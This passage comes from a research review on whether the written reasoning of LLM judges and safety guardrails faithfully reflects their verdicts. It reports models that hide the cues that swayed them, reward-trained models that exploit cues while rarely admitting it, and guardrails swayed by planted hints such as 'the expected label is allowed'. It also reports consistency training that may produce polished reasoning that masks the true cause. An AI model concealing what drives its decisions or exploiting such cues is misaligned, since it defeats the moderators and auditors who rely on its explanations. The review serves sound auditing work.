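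The researchers define the verdict shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables give the net difference in how often the judge picked the first text. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the raw rates for GPT-4o. The model picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, and more did if some moved in the opposite direction.

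The acknowledgement rate is the share of all explanations that mention the cue. These are the results for dates, with shifts in percentage points:

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: acknowledged | Stories: shift | Stories: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
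| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, had a shift of 71 points on stories and never mentioned the dates.

None of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the date, including those for the verdicts that the labels changed. Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret, because the explanations that mention dates might cover all of the changed verdicts or only a few of them.

A mention is not evidence that the cue affected the verdict, either. On factual answers, 46% of Qwen's explanations and 25% of Gemma's mentioned the author's ethnicity, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted their verdicts by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. In contrast, Qwen's verdicts favored stories labeled "educated" by 74 points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education.

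The date may be relevant, since a reader might reasonably distrust a factual answer from 1950. That would make the shift easier to defend, but the judge's explanation could then have included that reason.

All six models are old by the standards of late 2026. The prompt also requires the selected text first and the reason second, so the explanations justify a verdict the model has already given. The results therefore provide little evidence about traces that a guardrail writes before its verdict.

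### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a way to make judges less sensitive to cues. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older type of program that extracts sentences.

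Their remedy has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with a quotation.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The total scores decide the ranking.

In one test, judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and were then shown the true labels. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases when they had given it directly, and in 5% to 22% of cases with fixed notes.

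The remedy probably explains only part of this. With no labels shown, judges using fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while judges giving a direct verdict almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few preferences to revise. Showing a judge the true labels also prompts it to reconsider, and some judges might have changed their verdicts if the researchers had simply asked again.

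Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This shifted direct judges' verdicts towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, but shifted verdicts made with fixed notes by at most 2 points. Telling judges to consider the four criteria without fixing any notes increased the shift to 9 to 14 points. The prompt for that version still puts the verdict before the explanation, so this result does not show that reasoning first is harmful. The study gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

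A guardrail could use the same method by quoting the relevant facts of a request before it considers the policy. In the lease case, it would have to record both the lease and the changed locks. But writing the notes first controls only the order of the steps. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print includes the labels, so a label could influence which evidence the judge picks for its notes. Similarly, the words "without a key" could lead a guardrail to quote the changed locks and leave out the lease, and it would then base its verdict on biased notes.

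### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a trace before they answer, so running a cue test on them is closer to testing a guardrail that reasons before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, they added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the cue changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

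Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit cues through reinforcement learning. The models used the cues more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This could matter for guardrails whose training rewards only correct labels. If unsafe examples in the training data often share a superficial feature, the reward would reinforce using that feature but not mentioning it.

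In *Lie to Me*, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched from a different answer to the cued one. Claude Sonnet 4 read the traces and judged whether each presented the cue as a reason for the answer.

| Cue | Switches to the cued answer | Acknowledged |
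|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the traces acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size, measured by the number of parameters used per token, explained only about 7% of the variation.

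Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking because deferring to others conflicts with their training to reason independently. Chance switches could also explain part of the gap. The sixth cue moved the wrong option to position A without adding any text, and models switched to that option 186 times. If most of those switches happened by chance, a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row of the table could have too. Removing 186 unacknowledged switches would raise that row's acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 50%, but would barely change the last row's.

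DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young's cues were more explicit, and the one about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information. The model may also have changed between the two studies, and the judges used different criteria. The acknowledgement rate is therefore not a fixed property of a model, so a developer can't simply look it up before building a guardrail on that model.

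Young also searched the traces and the final replies separately for words related to the cue. On average, about 87.5% of traces contained such a word, compared with 28.6% of replies. One of the widest gaps was for gpt-oss-120b, where 93.0% of traces and none of the replies contained one. OpenAI built the larger gpt-oss-safeguard from this model.

Young reads this gap as models suppressing what they recognised while thinking. A simpler possibility is that replies to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the thinking. Either way, a moderation system that logs only the rationale in gpt-oss-safeguard's formatted output could lose the text most likely to mention a cue. Young did not test the safeguard model, and OpenAI's later training may have changed how it divides its explanation between its thinking and its final output.

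### Silence about cues that had no effect

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with only 20.7% of responses mentioning the cue under an ordinary instruction to think step by step. Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When then asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it.

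However, the 20.7% covers every question with a cue, including those where the model ignored it. Across Mehta's ordinary condition and one where models were told their reasoning was monitored, 3,008 responses did not mention the cue. The model chose the cued answer in only 382 of these, or 13%. In the rest, it had not followed the cue, so omitting the cue hid little or nothing about how it reached the answer.

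Answers to the follow-up question are weak evidence too. Asking a model whether it noticed a hint suggests that there was one, and the model could still find the cue in the conversation. When Mehta asked about the 382 responses that matched the cue without mentioning it, the models gave denials for 317. Very few models denied noticing the cue, so most of these denials were presumably about its influence. Some may have been true, since Mehta counted every choice of the cued option as following the cue, and a model could have made the same mistake without the cue.

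Telling models that their reasoning was monitored raised the acknowledgement rate by only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. Directly instructing them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%. But in 220 trials with the same instruction and no hint, Mehta's method still classified 68.2% of responses as reporting one.

The method searched for keywords, including "hint", "metadata" and "tag", so it would count a model that followed the instruction and wrote "I see no hints or metadata tags" as reporting a cue. The false-report rate is therefore probably too high, and the 100% may be inflated too.

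The instruction also had a drawback that does not depend on keywords. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models chose the cued wrong answer 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%. Mehta suggests that discussing a cue makes it more prominent. The conditions did not use matched questions, so some of the difference may come from harder questions. Still, a developer who wants a guardrail to list irrelevant features of each request should check whether listing them changes the verdicts.

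### What counts as acknowledgement

Even when researchers agree on which cases to count, they can disagree about whether a trace acknowledges the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways:

| Method | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 patterns of words | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a vote by three language models on the remaining traces | 82.6% |
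| Claude Sonnet 4 reads every trace | 69.7% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 12.9 points, but the methods disagree more on some cues. For the professor cue, the combined method counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging it, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. The combined method counted 883 traces that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted 2 that the combined method did not. For the grader cue, the two rates were only 2.9 points apart.

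Young traces most of the disagreement to sentences like "The professor suggested B. After careful analysis, I also arrive at B." A word search counts this as an acknowledgement because it mentions the professor. Sonnet had to judge whether the trace gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, which this trace does not.

When the prompt contained tags, the disagreement was reversed. Sonnet counted vague mentions of an "expected format" in some traces as references to the tags, but the word search missed them.

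The choice of method can also change which model looks best. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the combined method and third under Sonnet.

Young considers both readings defensible without choosing between them, and had no human labels to check them against. The explanation's purpose can determine which one to use. In all of these cases the model had switched to the cued answer, so a trace that presents the answer as independently reached is probably wrong about the cause. Such a trace would mislead someone appealing a decision, so the stricter standard is better for them. A developer looking for possible influences to test could use even a passing mention of the cue.

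The two methods would give different results in the same way on the trace in the running example. The trace begins, "The user wants to open a locked door without a key," but the argument that follows doesn't use the phrase "without a key." If that phrase had changed the verdict, a word search would count it as acknowledged, while a strict judge would find that the explanation attributes the verdict to something else.

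Young recommends reporting a range of rates from several methods instead of a single rate. That would show the uncertainty, but these three methods all rely on the text alone and could share mistakes.

### Whether silence means the trace is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the cue test itself because they think an incomplete explanation can still be faithful. They support this view with three kinds of experiments on traces that changed with a cue but did not mention it.

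In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed for more than 20% of the silent traces in many settings, and for up to 72% in one test of larger models. These traces contributed to the answer even though they omitted the cue, but a trace can affect an answer and still misstate why the model was leaning toward it.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that the model can report the cue but often leaves it out for lack of space.

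The measure rises with k for any model that mentions the cue occasionally. If each trace mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each trace independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it. A model that omits the cue from seven out of eight traces could therefore produce the reported result, but an auditor normally sees only one trace per verdict.

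The measure is also sensitive to errors by the judge, the language model used to detect mentions. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If it wrongly reported a mention in 5% of traces without one, the chance of at least one false mention in 16 such traces would be 56%. The curves stayed almost flat for two other cues in the smaller models, which suggests that false mentions were rare there, but the judge may have made more mistakes with the professor cue. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test using only traces without any of the cue's words, and their conclusions held.

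The most informative experiment separates two routes by which a cue can influence an answer. Let x be the original question and x′ the question with the cue, and let r and r′ be the traces that the model writes for each. P is the probability of the cued answer:

- Direct effect: P(x′, r) − P(x, r)
- Indirect effect: P(x, r′) − P(x, r)

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter gives the model the original question, without the cue, together with the trace it wrote when the cue was present. If the cued answer becomes more likely, the trace must carry some of the cue's influence.

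With the professor cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. With tags that gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, so the model mostly took the answer directly from the tags rather than through the trace. For one reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, so the trace made the cued answer less likely.

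These results show that a reasoning trace can help produce a decision even when it doesn't mention what influenced the model, but such a trace still doesn't explain the decision well. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument produces the answer, a reader who sees only the argument won't learn that the bias came from the professor's opinion.

### Detecting an unfaithful trace from its text

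Cue tests give a rate over many cases, but an auditor often needs to know whether to trust a single trace. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this problem. Four models wrote more than 1,000 traces for questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps that led them to judge a trace unfaithful.

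The experts judged the traces from the text alone, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps, one-sided selection of evidence, and arguments that seemed to start from the answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, readers cannot tell from the text whether it matches the model's process, so the labels record which traces look unfaithful. The experts agreed closely, but they could have applied the guidelines consistently even if the guidelines didn't measure faithfulness. They called 52% of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with correct answers, perhaps partly because bad reasoning looks unfaithful even when the model actually used it.

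Shen and colleagues then compared 11 automatic methods against these labels. The best was usually a language model that read the whole trace and judged its faithfulness, with F1 scores from 41.6 to 79.2 depending on the questions and which model wrote the trace. It did worst on traces by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Methods that intervene, for example by adding a mistake to the trace and checking whether the answer changes, generally scored lower.

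The benchmark's labels come from people who read the traces, which gives an advantage to a model that also reads them, so the scores don't show that reading works better than intervention. An intervention could correctly show that a well-written trace had no effect on the answer, and the benchmark would count this as an error if the experts had found the trace convincing. The scores are better evidence of how well a language model can imitate an expert reviewer, which could help a moderation team decide which traces to examine more closely.

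### From exam questions to guardrails

A guardrail might mention the cues that influenced its verdict less often than a model taking an exam does. Its policy lists the considerations that count, and a cue such as another moderator's opinion is not one of them, so a guardrail trained to reason from the policy may leave it out of its trace. Some guardrails have also been trained on traces that conceal a decisive factor. In the work of Ferrao and colleagues, for example, the teacher model had the correct label but was instructed not to say so.

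The type of cue may matter as much as it did in the exams. A user's claim that "my lawyer says this is fine" applies social pressure, much like the professor's opinion in Young's tests. Adding "the expected label is 'allowed'" is closer to the grader cue. If the exam results carry over, a guardrail's trace would be more likely to acknowledge the expected label than the lawyer's opinion.

Which details count as irrelevant depends on the policy. In the lease request, "while she's at work" could be a sign of risk under E3, so it is reasonable for a guardrail to respond to it. The person's sex is irrelevant because E1 to E3 do not mention it. A developer could change "she" to "he", run both versions many times, and compare the difference in verdicts with the variation between runs of the same version. If the guardrail flagged the original more often and its traces never mentioned sex, the developer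 could pair a trace about risk from the original with the altered request. A rise in the probability of "violates" would show that the bias had affected the verdict through an argument about risk that did not mention sex.

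## Whether the reasoning follows the policy and the verdict follows the reasoning

An explanation can include every factor that influenced the verdict and still be a bad argument. The guardrail may misread a rule, or its reasoning may support one verdict while it gives the other. Some researchers look for these faults by having a language model grade the explanation. Others change the policy and check whether the verdict changes too.

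### From policy to reasoning to verdict

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, describe a guardrail's work as a path from the policy C to the reasoning R to the verdict Y. Policy grounding concerns the step from C to R, where the guardrail applies the policy to the request X, and entailment concerns the step from R to Y. Language models grade each step on a ten-point scale, and a weighted average gives the overall consistency score:

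consistency = λ · grounding(C, X, R) + (1 − λ) · entailment(R, Y)

A high grade on one measure can offset a low grade on the other. With equal weights, flawless reasoning followed by a verdict that contradicts it could score 10 for grounding and 1 for entailment, an average of 5.5.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contradiction. In under-enforcement, the reasoning finds harm but the verdict is "safe", which can let harmful content through. The earlier trace that ends with "E3 applies" before the verdict "allowed" is an example. In over-enforcement, the reasoning finds no harm but the verdict is "unsafe", which blocks people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a guardrail's reasoning might conclude that the lease settles the matter under E2, but its verdict still flags the request.

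Both grades can be perfect even if the written reasoning plays no part in the verdict. The formula contains only the reasoning that the guardrail actually wrote, so it cannot measure whether the verdict depends on that reasoning. For example, a guardrail that reacts to the words "without a key" and then writes a defensible argument from E3 would get full marks.

### What the entailment judge measures

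ConsisGuard's entailment judge is instructed to assess more than whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. It also sees the request, and it deducts points if the reasoning ignores context and this leads to a misjudgement. For example, if a guardrail writes, "E2 covers only owners, so E1 applies," and flags the tenant, the verdict follows from the reasoning, but the judge could deduct points because the reasoning is wrong.

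The instructions also require at least one explicit chain of evidence for a "harmful" verdict, but reasoning that rules out every potential harm for an "unharmful" one. For example, "The user is on the lease, so E2 allows this" leads directly to "allowed", but the judge could deduct points because the reasoning doesn't consider E3.

In one of the project's main findings, Wang and colleagues grouped outputs by consistency score and found that groups with lower scores also had lower F1. They suggest that unreliable use of the policy goes with worse detection. But a judge that deducts points for mistaken verdicts would produce some of this pattern by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may inherit the judge's biases and recommend more human validation.

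### Training for consistency

ConsisGuard's training starts with content from GuardReasoner's dataset. DeepSeek-R1 is given the correct label and writes the reasoning for it, so the text is label-conditioned, as described earlier. Wang and colleagues discard examples whose consistency score falls below a threshold and train small Qwen models on the rest. Filtering on both the grounding and entailment grades gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 81.6 on harmful prompts, compared with 79.9 without the grounding grade and 80.9 without the entailment grade.

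A further stage works on the model's internal activity. Language models contain many attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, which measures how internal components affect the output, to find the heads that matter most for writing the reasoning and those that matter most for the decision. They add up the average activity of each group to get a reasoning vector u and a decision vector w. Examples with high consistency scores supply fixed reference vectors u₀ and w₀, and training reduces this quantity:

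‖u − u₀‖² + ‖w − w₀‖² + η · ‖(w − u) − (w₀ − u₀)‖²

The last term is meant to preserve the connection between reasoning and decision by comparing the difference between the model's two vectors with the difference between the reference vectors. But if u equals u₀ and w equals w₀, this term is zero, so it adds no new target and only penalises drift between the two vectors during training. It also doesn't measure whether the decision heads use the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose the reference examples by grading text, so the model may have ignored its reasoning in some of them.

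The results for the 7-billion-parameter model show what each stage adds:

| Training | F1, prompts | Consistency, prompts | F1, responses | Consistency, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.9 | 8.02 | 68.1 | 8.42 |
| Internal alignment without the filtered reasoning | 75.9 | 9.13 | 77.9 | 9.30 |
| Filtered reasoning without internal alignment | 81.1 | 9.11 | 80.8 | 9.09 |
| Both | 81.6 | 9.39 | 81.7 | 9.41 |

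Adding internal alignment to the filtered reasoning raised F1 by less than a point and consistency by about 0.3. The consistency gain is small for this measure. In a separate comparison, consistency was 8.39 instead of 8.02 for the same base model, although its F1 scores on prompts were identical. The full ConsisGuard beats the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner by less than a point on both tasks. The two started from different base models, so the method may not be responsible for the difference.

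Consistency and accuracy can also diverge, so a developer who chooses a model by consistency alone may pick a less accurate one. The two middle rows have almost the same consistency on prompts, but their F1 scores differ by about five points. When Wang and colleagues replaced internal alignment with direct preference optimisation, which GuardReasoner uses in its second stage, consistency on prompts rose to 9.65 while F1 fell to 80.7.

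Under- and over-enforcement both became rarer with the filtered data, and rarer again with internal alignment. Wang and colleagues show this in a chart but do not state the rates, so a developer cannot tell how often ConsisGuard still contradicts itself.

### Faithful or only consistent

Training can remove contradictions in two ways, both of which would raise the consistency score. The verdict may come to follow the reasoning, which would make the explanation more faithful. Or the model may learn to write reasoning that suits a verdict it has already reached, which would make the text more consistent but no more faithful.

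Higher accuracy does not show that a guardrail's verdicts depend on its reasoning, because Na found with LeanGuard that a guardrail can classify content well without writing any reasoning. To test this, Wang and colleagues would need to replace ConsisGuard's reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and see whether the verdict changed. They present consistency as a requirement separate from chain-of-thought faithfulness, and their experiments support only the claim about consistency.

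Training a guardrail not to contradict itself may even make some problems harder to find. If a guardrail writes "E3 applies" and then allows the request, a moderator can see that its written conclusion didn't determine the verdict. After consistency training, the same guardrail might allow the request for the same hidden reason but write an argument from E2 that supports the verdict. OpenAI made the opposite trade-off with gpt-oss-safeguard. It left the model's reasoning unpolished and warned that the reasoning may not reflect the policy.

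Consistent explanations are still useful to a company that has to publish a reason with each decision, and consistency may be its main requirement. But the company can't use them to predict what its guardrail will do when the facts change slightly.

### Whether models stand by their own reasons

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked models whether their own reasons for a toxicity judgment were good enough. For 1,024 texts from each of five datasets of potentially toxic writing, four open-weight models decided whether the text was toxic and listed their reasons. The prompt required those reasons to be non-redundant and jointly sufficient. In new conversations, the researchers showed each model the text with some or all of its reasons and asked whether any more were required.

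Their tests rely on an asymmetry similar to the one in ConsisGuard's judging instructions. They argue that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient alone, because a single threat makes a text toxic whether or not it also contains a slur. Every reason for calling a text harmless, they argue, should be necessary, because a text without threats may still contain slurs. They therefore showed the model one reason at a time for toxic texts, expecting it to need no others, and left out one reason at a time for harmless texts, expecting it to detect that something was missing.

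The table shows how often three of the models gave the expected answer, as a range across the five datasets. For the full list, the models were asked whether the text itself supplied any further reason.

| Model | Full list is enough | One reason is enough (toxic) | A reason is missing (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89–98% | 8–30% | 1–9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46–62% | 73–81% | 12–28% |
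| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0% | 44–73% |

The largest model nearly always upheld its full list, but it rarely accepted a single reason as sufficient or identified a missing one. Ministral seems to do well in the last column only because its output called for more reasons almost regardless of those it already had. Llama 3.1 8B often contradicted itself within a single answer. It classified its list as complete about half the time, yet it supplied further reasons in at least 80% of cases.

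Mothilal and colleagues combine the decision and any extra reasons into a score for each reason's sufficiency:

sufficiency = w · C · (1 − I)

The weight w is 1 if the model calls the reason sufficient, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it calls the reason insufficient. C is the model's confidence in that answer, calculated from its token probabilities, and I is high when the model adds new reasons with high confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, w and C together averaged about 0.61, but the extra reasons lowered the final score to about 0.36. A model therefore scores lower if it calls a reason sufficient but then adds more reasons as though it were insufficient.

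The assumption that each reason should be sufficient on its own does not fit every policy. In the lease request, the changed locks and the plan to enter while the other occupant is at work might each be too little to trigger E3, but a moderator could reasonably flag the request because of the two together. A model that judged each reason insufficient on its own would then be applying E3 properly, but this test would count it as inconsistent.

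The prompts also did not tell the models that they had written the reasons themselves. A model that asked for more may have done so because the question seemed to invite additions, not because it had abandoned its own argument. Even a model that passed every test would have shown only self-consistency, which Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge may not be enough for faithfulness. The models are now old, and newer ones may follow the questions better.

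### Deleting and reordering the rules

ConsisGuard uses a fixed policy with 25 risk categories. A guardrail that had memorised what usually counts as harmful could do well under such a policy, and produce reasoning that fits it, without using the rules it is given. An experimenter has to change the rules to test whether a guardrail uses them.

*LPG* reports such a test on unsafe items from DynaBench, a dataset whose items come with about 14 rules on average. The test deleted only the rule or rules that each item violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". A separate test on another dataset, GuardSet-X, kept every rule but changed their order.

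| Model | Verdict turns safe after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B is a specialised guardrail trained to apply whatever rules a developer supplies, yet it did worst in the deletion test. In the lease example, this would be like deleting E3 and finding that the guardrail still flags the tenant, although E2 now clearly allows the request. LPG's developers conclude that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies. DynaGuard was also trained on DynaBench, so it may have learned which kinds of content are usually unsafe there. Or one of the remaining rules may have seemed to cover the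 same content.

The developers do not state whether the percentages cover all unsafe items or only those the model had flagged under the full policy. Other published figures suggest the latter. The accuracy and F1 scores on DynaBench imply that the thinking version of Qwen caught about three times as many violations as the ordinary version. The ordinary version therefore caught at most about a third of them, so it could not have changed its verdict from unsafe to safe on 64% of all unsafe items. If the percentages cover only flagged items, each model was tested on a different set, and ordinary Qwen's result is based on relatively few cases.

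That makes the exact ranking uncertain, but the gap between 82% and 36% is too large to dismiss. The thinking version caught slightly more violations than DynaGuard-8B, so it did not reach the higher figure by labeling nearly everything safe. Written reasoning may therefore help a model use the rules it is given. However, the test changes only the policy and does not alter the trace the model writes, so it does not show whether the verdict depends on the trace's content.

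Changing the order of the rules should not affect a verdict unless a rule's meaning depends on its position. E3 refers to E2 by name, so it would override E2 anywhere in the list. The models ran without random sampling, yet reordering the rules changed Qwen3-4B's verdict on about a fifth of the items and GuardReasoner-3B's on about a third. Reordering lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by seven points and raised GuardReasoner's by six, but the rise is no more reassuring because it also shows that rule order affected the verdicts.

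The standard deviations of the consistency rates, from 31 to 47 points, follow from the averages in the last column and add no information, though the LPG paper takes their size as further evidence of arbitrary changes. If every item scores either 0 or 1 and a share p scores 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For p = 0.796 this gives 40.3 points, the figure the paper reports for Qwen3-4B.

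### Making the guardrail cite a rule

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) was designed to address these failures by dividing the work into three stages. The model first infers the user's intent, which is meant to expose requests disguised as fiction or role-play. It then identifies the relevant rules and checks whether the request violates them. Finally, it gives a verdict, which must include the numbers of any violated rules if it is "unsafe". For the lease request, the whole output might be "unsafe, policy 3".

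That output is short because LPG does not write out its first two stages. After processing the request and the rules, the model passes its final internal state through a small network and feeds the result back in as if it were the next word. It does this four times for the intent and six times for the policy, then writes the verdict in words. These ten steps replace hundreds of tokens of reasoning. On the policy benchmarks, LPG took about 0.7 seconds per item, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with thinking.

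A larger model supplies the text that these hidden stages learn from. It knows the correct verdict and the violated rules, and it writes both a full explanation and a short summary of each stage. Training then pushes LPG in two main ways:

- The base model has to reconstruct each summary from that stage's vectors, which encourages the vectors to carry information about the user's intent and the rules.
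- LPG's internal state just before the verdict has to match the state that follows full written reasoning. Without this requirement, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by almost 20 points.

The developers also paired almost every training item with a different list of rules in a random order, so that the model could not rely on a rule's position. To test this, they altered DynaBench by shuffling half of the rule lists and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe items. LPG's accuracy fell from 73.9% on the original set to 72.2% on the altered one, while a smaller version of DynaGuard fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. This suggests that LPG responds to changes in the rules. However, DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the altered set, almost the same as LPG, despite its poor result in the deletion test. Ordinary Qwen3-4B improved from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because the altered set contains more safe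 items and this model tends to answer "safe". The developers give no separate result for LPG on rule deletions, which would have been a clearer test.

The hidden stages improve accuracy somewhat. A version trained without them scored 68.1% on DynaBench, about four points below LPG, while full written reasoning scored about one point above LPG. But an auditor sees only a rule number. If LPG cited E1 because it misread E2 as covering only owners, the output would not reveal the mistake. The auditor also cannot check whether the verdict follows from the reasoning, because the reasoning is not written out. After training, LPG discards the parts that reconstructed the summaries, so unlike LR-Guard, it cannot write out its hidden stages on request.

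When a guardrail cites a rule by number, a developer can easily check the citation by deleting that rule and running the same request again. If the verdict stays "unsafe" and the guardrail now cites a rule that plainly does not apply, the original citation probably did not explain the decision.

### Changing what a rule requires

Deleting a rule is a crude test, because a guardrail could pass by checking only whether any rule mentions the topic. Narrowing a rule keeps the topic and changes only what the rule forbids. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a case in which a guardrail missed such a change. The original policy let an AI agent keep public analytics data for up to 90 days, and the agent asked to keep it for exactly 90. After an edit reduced the limit to 30 days, the guardrail still answered that the request complied. Although this is only one case, it shows that a model can fail to apply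 the current wording of a relevant rule in its prompt.

*SingGuard* (2026) addresses this in training by editing the policy's rules and working out a new label for the same item under the edited policy. The edits add exemptions, move boundaries or change which rule takes priority. In the lease example, an edit might add to E3 that changed locks alone do not count as a sign of risk. Depending on the edit, the label may switch from unsafe to safe, switch from safe to unsafe, or stay the same. This encourages the guardrail to use each rule's wording, because neither the topic nor the number of edits determines the label.

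Exceptions are harder, and the entry policy contains one. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that receive their policy in the prompt, starts with a set of base rules and then adds others that modify them. Each exception must specify the rule it overrides, what triggers it and the standard that applies instead. The base rules must stay unchanged, so any change in the correct verdict comes from the added rules. E3 would nearly fit this format, but the benchmark also requires criteria on which two annotators would agree, and "signs that the entry could put another person at risk" probably fails that requirement. Some apparent failures of policy grounding may come from rules that competent people would also apply differently from one another.

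### Whether the guardrail points to the right evidence

A guardrail can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, by citing the wrong rule or relying on the wrong part of the text. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrails on 5,000 sets, each containing a user's prompt, an AI model's reasoning and its reply. Three other language models had labelled each part safe or unsafe and quoted the words that supported their labels. The researchers kept a quotation only if it matched the source exactly and came from a model whose label matched the majority's. In a check of 1,000 items, human annotators agreed closely with the labels.

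Only some of the guardrails name a risk category, and only three families explain their verdicts. These are their F1 scores on prompts:

| Guardrail | Safe or unsafe | Risk category | Overlap with quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 16.6% | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 53.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 62.3% | 10.7% |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6% | – | 9.5% |

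PolyGuard had the best verdicts of all 18 guardrails but rarely named the right category. A lower score on categories is expected, because choosing among nine categories is harder than choosing between two labels, and some harmful prompts fit several categories. PolyGuard may also have reverted to the categories it learned in training. Still, someone appealing one of its decisions would often argue about the wrong rule.

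The evidence scores look much worse, but they are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues count the words that an explanation shares with the quotation:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the explanation + words in the quotation)

The scores appear to come from comparing whole explanations with short quotations, which lowers the score of any guardrail that gives long explanations. Suppose the quotation from the lease request is "my ex changed the locks last week", which has seven words. A 100-word explanation that repeated all seven would score only 13%, about the same as the best results in the study. A correct paraphrase could score even lower. Safe content may have no words to quote, because it is safe when nothing in it breaks a rule. The low scores therefore do not show that guardrails usually rely on the wrong evidence.

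In one case, Octopus correctly labelled the prompt, the reasoning and the reply as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe passages. A moderator who trusted the verdicts might never notice this. In another case, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless overview of investment products because it treated the overview as unqualified financial advice. The verdict was wrong but followed from the reasoning, and the explanation made the misapplied rule easy to find. A developer could add an exemption for general information about investments and rerun the item to see whether the verdict changes.

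## What happens when one layer's reasoning feeds the next

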